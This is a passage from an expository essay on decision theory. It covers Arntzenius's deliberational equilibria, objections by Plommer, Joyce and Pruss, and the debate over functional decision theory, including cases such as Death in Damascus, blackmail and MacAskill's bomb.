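An evidentialist in Johnny's place values pushing the button at −89 from the start, so she doesn't push it. She will not regret this as long as deliberation doesn't change her credences conditional on her acts. Arntzenius notes that deliberation might change these credences, and that Jeffrey and Eells relied on this possibility when they defended EDT.

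### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Arntzenius's solution is deliberational decision theory. He describes this part of his paper as little more than an exposition of work by Brian Skyrms, whose *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* appeared in 1990. Instead of becoming certain at once that he will push, Johnny changes his credence a little at a time:

1. He calculates the causal utility of each act from his current credences.
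2. He compares each act with the status quo, which in Skyrms's model is the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by his credences that he will perform them.
3. He raises his credence only in acts that are better than the status quo.
4. He adjusts his credence that he is a psychopath to fit, and starts again.

He stops when his own rule tells him to change nothing. He is then in deliberational equilibrium.

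The natural way to take the fourth step is to keep the credences conditional on each act fixed. If x is Johnny's credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9x, and the causal utility of pushing is

−100 × 0.9x + 10 × (1 − 0.9x) = 10 − 99x

| Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Causal utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 (his starting point) | 1/100 | 8.9 |
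| 1/20 | 9/200 | 5.05 |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 9/20 | −39.5 |
| 1 | 9/10 | −89 |

Pushing and not pushing are equally good when x is 10/99, so Johnny ends up about 10% confident that he will push and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath. Arntzenius gives the equilibrium as 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. These figures are a slip, because at those credences pushing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would have to keep deliberating.

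Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that there is always an equilibrium. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and situations and that the update rule is continuous, so small changes in your old credences make only small changes in your new ones. The theorem then guarantees at least one set of credences that the rule leaves unchanged. With two acts, you can see this on a graph of your new credence in one act against your old credence in it. Both run from 0 to 1, so an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the new credence equals the old.

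The theorem doesn't guarantee that deliberation will reach an equilibrium. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that a given update rule may have no stable equilibrium when there are more than two options. This matters less for Arntzenius because he treats the step-by-step account of deliberation as a dispensable aid. In his view, an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong credences, so she must always be in equilibrium.

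When a problem has several equilibria, Arntzenius requires an ideally rational person to be in one with the highest utility. *Back to ratificationism?*, a post on Schwarz's blog, gives a reason for such a rule: a deliberator who follows Skyrms's steps may start indifferent between her options and still end up in a poor equilibrium. But the post points out that in Skyrms's model evidence drives each change of credence, whereas a jump straight to the best equilibrium seems unrelated to evidence.

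The theory is also linked to game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only her own. Skyrms proved that the players' deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria if all the players start with the same credences about what everyone will do, treat each other's acts as independent, and know each other's update rules. Without such strong assumptions, the two kinds of equilibria may not coincide.

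### Back to the Yankees

Arntzenius doesn't apply his theory to the Yankees bets, where he assumed a causalist with no credences about her own bets. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, assumes that she has such credences and follows his theory.

Let q be her credence that she will bet on the Yankees. If the predictor has told her that she will win, the Yankees will win exactly when she bets on them, so her credence in a Yankees win is also q. If he has told her that she will lose, it is 1 − q. The causal utilities are then:

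| | Yankees bet | Red Sox bet |
|---|---|---|
| After "you will win" | 3q − 2 | 2 − 3q |
| After "you will lose" | 1 − 3q | 3q − 1 |

After she is told "you will win", both bets are stable. If she is sure that she will bet on the Yankees, that bet is worth 1 and the other −1. If she is sure that she will bet on the Red Sox, that bet is worth 2 and the other −2. There is a third equilibrium where she is two-thirds confident of betting on the Yankees (q = 2/3) and both bets are worth 0. The highest-utility rule selects the Red Sox bet, which is also Mary's choice as an evidentialist. This fits Weatherson's description of Arntzenius's theory as agreeing with EDT when both options are stable. The rule matters here because a step-by-step deliberator who started out more than two-thirds confident of betting on the Yankees would have settled on the Yankees.

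After "you will lose", neither bet is stable. The only equilibrium is at q = 1/3, where both bets are worth 0.

This agent can't earn the 70 cents a game that Arntzenius's causalist earns. Whenever the Yankees are going to win, the predictor can't truthfully say "you will win", because she would then bet on the Red Sox and lose. He must say "you will lose", which is true only if she bets on the Red Sox. So she loses $1 in nine games out of ten. Even if she wins $2 in the tenth, she loses an average of 70 cents a game, the same as Mary. If the bets are an objection to EDT, they are at least as strong an objection to Arntzenius's theory.

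### Credences in place of acts

In game theory, Johnny's equilibrium would correspond to a mixed decision, which is usually a decision to perform each act with a certain probability. Arntzenius rejects this reading because people seldom have a chance device to choose for them, and if they had one, they would face a different problem with infinitely many options. He thinks that making a mixed decision is just having certain credences about your acts when you finish deliberating. His theory therefore judges those credences rather than the acts. He admits that this is odd and isn't entirely happy with it, but he accepts it because it deals with cases like Johnny's and connects decision theory with game theory.

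Ahmed asks how Johnny can be 90% confident that he won't push if he is indifferent between the two acts. Hasn't he given up his agency? Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, answers that a donkey with two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and be confident of eating it, although it still likes the other just as much. But the donkey is confident because it has made up its mind, and if Johnny made up his mind not to push, he would want to push. Schwarz's other suggestion fits Johnny better. Perhaps a process below the level of reasons makes the final choice, and Johnny controls only how likely each act is.

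Ahmed also argues that a causalist is committed to pushing the button. He adds a second button that kills all psychopaths for a small fee, where pushing it is no evidence of being one. Pushing the second button is better than doing nothing, and pushing the first is better than pushing the second because it saves the fee. Pushing the first should therefore be better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pushing the first button depends on what else you can do. If the two buttons are your only options, you should expect to push the first and become confident that you are a psychopath. If you can do nothing instead, you should expect to do nothing most of the time. The two preferences come from different credences, so you can't combine them to derive a third.

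Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, also objects to the theory. He wants decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behavior, and ideally to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent. One could add a rule that an agent performs an act once she is certain that she will. That rule would cover Newcomb's problem, but it would give Johnny no instruction, because he never becomes certain what he will do.

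### The price of indecision

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, disputes the arithmetic behind the equilibrium. The theory values Johnny's undecided state at the average of his acts' causal utilities, which is 0. To show how this can go wrong, Plommer imagines that an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and that a fair coin decides whether they are both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100. The average value of the two fair bets is 0, but the rule for choosing between them always gives you the losing one.

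Pushing the button is like this, since Johnny mostly pushes in the situations where pushing kills him. On Plommer's version of the numbers, the equilibrium credence in pushing is 1/22, and the undecided state is worth about −4.3, not 0. With Arntzenius's numbers, the state is worth about −9, because Johnny has a credence of 10/99 in an act that is worth −89 to him if he performs it. In that state, each act taken by itself is still worth 0, so he would rather choose either of them outright, and the regret returns. The Yankees bettor is in a similar position after she is told "you will lose". The theory puts the value of her equilibrium at 0, although she knows she will lose $1 or $2.

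Plommer proves that every mixed decision has this defect in two-option cases like Johnny's if the credences conditional on each act stay fixed. The defect disappears if the predictor can foresee only the probabilities you settle on, not the resulting act.

Arntzenius can reply that indecision isn't an option in his theory, a point Gallow makes in a comment on Schwarz's post. If you list indecision as a further option that is sure to end badly, in equilibrium you give it no credence but still divide your credence between the other acts. You would then be both required and forbidden to be undecided. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but he thinks a theory that recommends it must take its bad consequences into account. Plommer accepts Johnny's equilibrium credences and concedes that the whole theory stands if decision theory judges only credences. But he thinks Arntzenius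 must give up the aim of avoiding regret, which motivated the theory.

### Choosing what you will regret

In his 2012 response to Arntzenius, Joyce gave up that aim. He also thinks Johnny should deliberate until he reaches equilibrium, but for a different reason. As Armendt explains, Joyce requires you to use all the free information that bears on your decision, and your deliberation keeps providing it until you reach equilibrium. At that point the acts are tied, and you may pick either, even if you know you will regret it.

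Plommer finds this more plausible but sees a difficulty in carrying it out. As Johnny's hand moves toward the button, he becomes more confident that he will push. If his confidence rises even slightly above the equilibrium, he prefers to stop, so he has to go through with an act that by then looks wrong to him.

Armendt thinks that CDT doesn't need the equilibrium requirement. According to CDT, you should always do whatever is best by your current credences. If Johnny has to act before he has thought about what his decision reveals, he should push, and if he has to act just after becoming sure that he will push, he should refrain. Deliberation takes time, and finding the exact equilibrium can be hard, as Arntzenius's own slip illustrates. Armendt advises that once you recognize a problem of this kind, you should just pick an act. He accepts foreseeable regret because no act in these problems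 avoids it.

An example in Alexander Pruss's *An immediate regret principle* (2025) makes the same point without psychopaths or near-perfect predictors. The paper begins with the principle that a decision is irrational if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret it. It then describes two closed boxes, of which you may take one. Someone who can predict your choice slightly better than chance, as a friend might, has put $1,000 in the box they thought you would not take. Suppose they are right 60% of the time. If you think you are equally likely to take either box, each is worth $500 to you, and you are in Arntzenius's equilibrium. But once you have decided on one, it is worth $400 and the other $600, so you regret your decision before you open the box.

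Pruss is inclined to treat this as a counterexample to his principle. He suggests a weaker principle, that learning you have rationally made a decision never requires you to regret it. The boxes are not a counterexample to this weaker principle if taking either one is neither rational nor irrational. The original principle supported taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer immediately wishes she had taken the extra money. The weaker principle implies only that one-boxing is not rational, and Pruss notes that it gives no argument for two-boxing.

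## Why functional decision theorists side with Irene

Arntzenius and Pruss ask whether you will regret your own decision, while Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether you envy someone else's. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he draws the opposite lesson from Joyce's dialogue, arguing that a rational person never envies another person's mere choice. You might envy people their genes if the predictor rewarded genes, but Rachel could have refused the $1,000 just as Irene did. Yudkowsky tells anyone in her position to "Just do the act you envy." He cared about the problem because he worked on AI that can rewrite itself, and he expected that an AI built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take only one once it foresaw a Newcomb problem.

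He also warns against defining the winner as someone other than the person with the money. People who refuse to jump off a cliff do better than people who jump, and it would be silly to complain that their refusal gives them an unfair advantage. A causalist can answer that refusing to jump keeps you alive, whereas refusing a banknote on Monday doesn't put a million in your account the Friday before.

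### Envying a choice or a disposition

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in 2010 that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. He gave the example of a man who ignores threats. People who know this have little reason to threaten him, so the disposition benefits him. But if someone threatens him anyway and means it, ignoring the threat may be a terrible choice. You can envy his peaceful life without thinking that he should ignore that threat.

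Functional decision theorists answer that the predictor responds only to what you choose, not to how you reason. Yudkowsky's essay imagines a different being, who rewards people for following a particular procedure, such as taking whichever option comes last alphabetically in English, and pays nothing to someone who makes the same choice for another reason. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone he expects to leave the thousand, so Rachel only has to be someone who would leave it, and she doesn't need Irene's personality or theory to do that.

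This answers the complaint that Rachel's way of thinking shuts her out, but it doesn't give her a reason to refuse on Monday. Irene's defenders still have to explain why Rachel should treat Friday's prediction as depending on Monday's choice.

### Two calculators

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in your beliefs and goals and returns an act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If the psychologist predicts Rachel by working through an accurate model of how she decides, he and Rachel are like the two calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two things can also match without it. If both calculators happen to be pink, for example, changing the color of one would make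 no difference to the other.

FDT keeps the shape of the earlier formulas:

U(A) = Σ Cr(S | do(F = A)) × u(A, S)

F is your decision function, and do(F = A) means supposing that its output is A. You let everything that depends on this output change with it, including the psychologist's prediction, and hold the rest fixed. With a psychologist of this kind, this gives the same values as Jeffrey's Equation.

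FDT and EDT give different advice when the correlation doesn't come from a prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidentialist abstains, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and her decision doesn't affect her risk of cancer. She leaves the thousand in Newcomb's problem but smokes in this one, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had considered inconsistent.

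Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causalist should see a difference between the two problems. She would readily make a binding promise to leave the thousand if it took effect before the prediction, but she would refuse to make one not to smoke. She can agree and still deny, as Rachel does, that the difference matters after the prediction.

Eells's defense of EDT would let the evidentialist smoke too, since her craving already tells her about the lesion. For this reason Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer a case about termites. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: your house has no termites and you will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites, which will cost you $1,000,000, and you won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that your house has no termites, so an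 evidentialist pays. Under both CDT and FDT you don't pay, because your choice affects whether you get such a letter but not whether you have termites.

### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

Joyce charges that the psychologist rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that anyone can invent a problem that does so. For example, followers of alphabetical decision theory choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is a bad rule in most situations, but they will get rich if a predictor pays exactly the people who use it. A causalist can say that Irene's success is no more impressive than theirs.

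Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is a bad one, so a friendly predictor is a good explanation of its success. Joyce can't assume that one-boxing is also irrational, because that is the point in dispute. They also think the comparison fails because Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, not for a method of choosing. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. It would be unfair to withhold the million because a brain scan shows that she is a causalist, but it is fair to withhold it because she is going to take the thousand, which she can avoid by predictably leaving the thousand behind. As far as they know, FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

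The section of the paper that defends this test uses Carl, a causalist, Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and Eve, an evidentialist, rather than Rachel and Irene. Its opponents are Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, and it doesn't mention Arntzenius. The paper cites him elsewhere on three points: causalists would choose to stop following CDT in future Newcomb problems, evidentialists can expect to suffer from learning more, and an unpredictable choice might let a causalist's deliberation settle.

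Yudkowsky and Soares point out a gap in this test in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes everyone who does what the copy does. Fiona is always punished and Carl may not be, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think Carl should have to play against a copy of himself instead, but they have no general method for constructing such matching games.

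Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a deeper difficulty. He had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He asks what kind of dependence they mean when they say that the outcome "depends only" on the agent's behavior. If they mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If they mean how the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, causalists will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He can find a reading on which followers of FDT do best in many fair problems, but that reading is tailored to FDT. So although the fairness test can distinguish Irene's riches from the alphabetical rule's, it can't show that Rachel's standard is wrong.

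### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein also apply FDT to decision instability, the problem that led Arntzenius to his own theory. In one case, you are in Damascus, and Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already perfectly predicted which city you will be in, and he must go there. You can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Your life is worth $1,000 to you, and you will survive only if you and Death are in different cities.

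Let x be your credence that you will stay. It is also your credence that Death will be in Damascus, so the causal utilities are:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − x)

U(flee) = 1,000x − 1

If you are 90% confident that you will stay, fleeing is worth 899 and staying only 100, so you become less confident that you will stay. Deliberation settles when the two options are worth the same, at a credence of 0.5005 in staying and 0.4995 in fleeing, and you die whichever you do.

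Soares and Levinstein read Arntzenius as holding that CDT ultimately determines what you should believe about your choice, but not which act is rational. They assume for the sake of argument that you toss a mental coin weighted to match your credences, and that Death can predict the toss too. You will then waste a dollar fleeing to Aleppo almost half the time. Fiona, who follows FDT, stays in Damascus, because if her decision function sent her to Aleppo, Death would be waiting there. She also has nothing to regret, since she doesn't think she would have lived if she had fled. FDT thus avoids regret in this case, as Arntzenius wanted, but only by changing what counts as the alternative you might regret missing.

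The wasted dollar is a weak objection to Arntzenius if his theory doesn't recommend fleeing. A variant that Soares and Levinstein take from Ahmed is harder for him to avoid. In this variant, fleeing is free, and you can pay $1 for a truly random coin to choose your city. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so buying it gives you an even chance of survival. Whatever you believe about Death, the causal formula values the coin at 499 and at least one of the two cities at 500 or more. In equilibrium you must therefore be certain that you won't buy the coin, which makes you certain that you will die. Fiona buys it. Schwarz denies that CDT goes wrong in this case, but a theory that covers only what you should believe doesn't escape the problem.

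Egan's psychopath button is harder for FDT than Damascus, because FDT's advice depends on what psychopathy is. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath is a matter of how you would act in various circumstances. On that view, Fiona refrains because pushing the button would make her a psychopath. They admit that psychopathy could also be a condition that partly controls her actions, which would require a different calculation.

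### An option you know to be worse

The theory behind Fiona's success can also require you to accept ruin. Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion and can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

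Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the probability that he blackmails someone who would refuse is 0.0009. A person who would refuse then loses $900 on average, and a person who would pay loses $1,000, so Fiona refuses. She refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

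They try to make this kind of choice more attractive with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. Paying then gains you nothing, so Carl and Eve would not pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Many people think you should pay, though paying has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 when you can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently partly because it feels wrong to betray someone who saved your life. But if that feeling makes paying seem right, the case is poor evidence about what someone who cares only about the money should do. Schwarz notes that a causalist with enough pride would also refuse blackmail, and one who cared about her fellow prisoner would cooperate with him, and neither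 would need a new decision theory.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain the outcome of each option, you should take the best one. He describes two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb, and if you take that box, you will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and left a note explaining that she put the bomb on the left because she predicted you would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

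Under CDT and EDT, you pay the $100. Under FDT, you take the bomb, because someone disposed to go left would almost certainly have found the left box empty and kept the $100. By FDT's calculation, paying is better only if burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, answered in the comments that you should judge a choice by the probabilities you would have had before seeing the bomb. By that standard, someone who takes the left box is like a gambler who accepted a very good bet and lost. But unlike the gambler, who can't withdraw the bet after the dice fall, the person in front of the bomb hasn't yet taken a box. MacAskill thinks this difference settles the question, while Demski thinks it doesn't matter.

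Wei Dai, the cryptographer who proposed a related theory called updateless decision theory, concedes more. He asks what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw no bomb, what you do when you see one is a separate decision, and his theory allows you to go right. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person could reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation and that going right saves her life if she isn't, so she should go right. Dai's theory can't give this answer, because it doesn't allow you to care about yourself more than about your copies. He considers this a problem for applying the theory to humans, but not to an AI without selfish values.

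Schwarz offers another case in which FDT seems to make people worse off. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, you would probably not exist, so under FDT you have children and are miserable. A causalist in your position stays childless. One reader objected that if every ancestor had reasoned identically, the story would need an endless line of miserable fathers. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean the match between generations to be perfect. He also rejects the test that favors FDT, which counts how rarely its followers meet a blackmailer. He would compare how people do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them, but admits he can't prove his test is better.

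### What the psychologist knows about Rachel

FDT recommends Irene's choice only if the psychologist's prediction depends on her decision function. Joyce says that the psychologist knows people well enough to predict them, but not how he does it. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like running the chooser's reasoning. For example, a predictor might look only at where you come from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. On the most natural interpretation of FDT, that is a mere correlation, like the lesion, and you should take both boxes. If Joyce's psychologist works this way, FDT recommends Rachel's choice.

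Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against a predictor this crude, though he thinks some cases will be less clear. If one Scot in ten two-boxes because of a fairy tale they all read as children, supposing that you choose differently might mean supposing that they do too. MacAskill thinks that accepting two-boxing here gives up much of the appeal of FDT, because people who favor one-boxing don't usually ask how the prediction was made. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours does. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the two machines compute different things, but if its meaning is reversed, they compute the same thing in different notation.

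The formula for FDT has a related difficulty, because a function's output is a matter of logic. If your decision function outputs "take the bill", supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition, including both that the account is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this lack the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Demski thinks that causalists face a similar problem, since they too take the causal structure of a case as given, and that any theory for agents who can prove things about their own choices must deal with it. Even if he is right, FDT doesn't yet specify how much an imperfect psychologist's prediction would change if Rachel's decision function had a different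 output. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a version of which appeared in a philosophy journal (Levinstein and Soares 2020), doesn't specify this either.

### Rational acts and good commitments

MacAskill suggests keeping CDT and using it to assess characters as well as acts. On this view, it is best to be a person who cooperates or refuses blackmail, even though the act itself is irrational. This is almost exactly what Rachel tells Irene. Demski objects that this leaves CDT in an awkward position, because a causalist who could choose how to make her later decisions would often choose FDT, while a functional decision theorist would keep FDT.

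The argument resumed in the summer of 2026. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July post by a published decision theorist, concedes that FDT may be underdefined and proposes a more precise variant designed to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. It argues that a predictor who considers what you would do in situations that may never arise is playing a game against you, and that this is why a sensible strategy can look irrational in one unlucky branch.

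Another post from that month, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, goes further toward Rachel's position. It proposes that you commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. You would then pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and even take the box with the bomb, as under FDT, but you could admit that these acts are irrational when the time comes to do them. The post presents this as a version that academic philosophers could accept, but favors the original view as closer to the truth.

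One reader of the post refused the compromise because they wanted to win the argument over what "rational" means. Rachel could easily accept the compromise. But she made no commitment before Friday, and commitment theory gives her no reason to refuse the bill on Monday.
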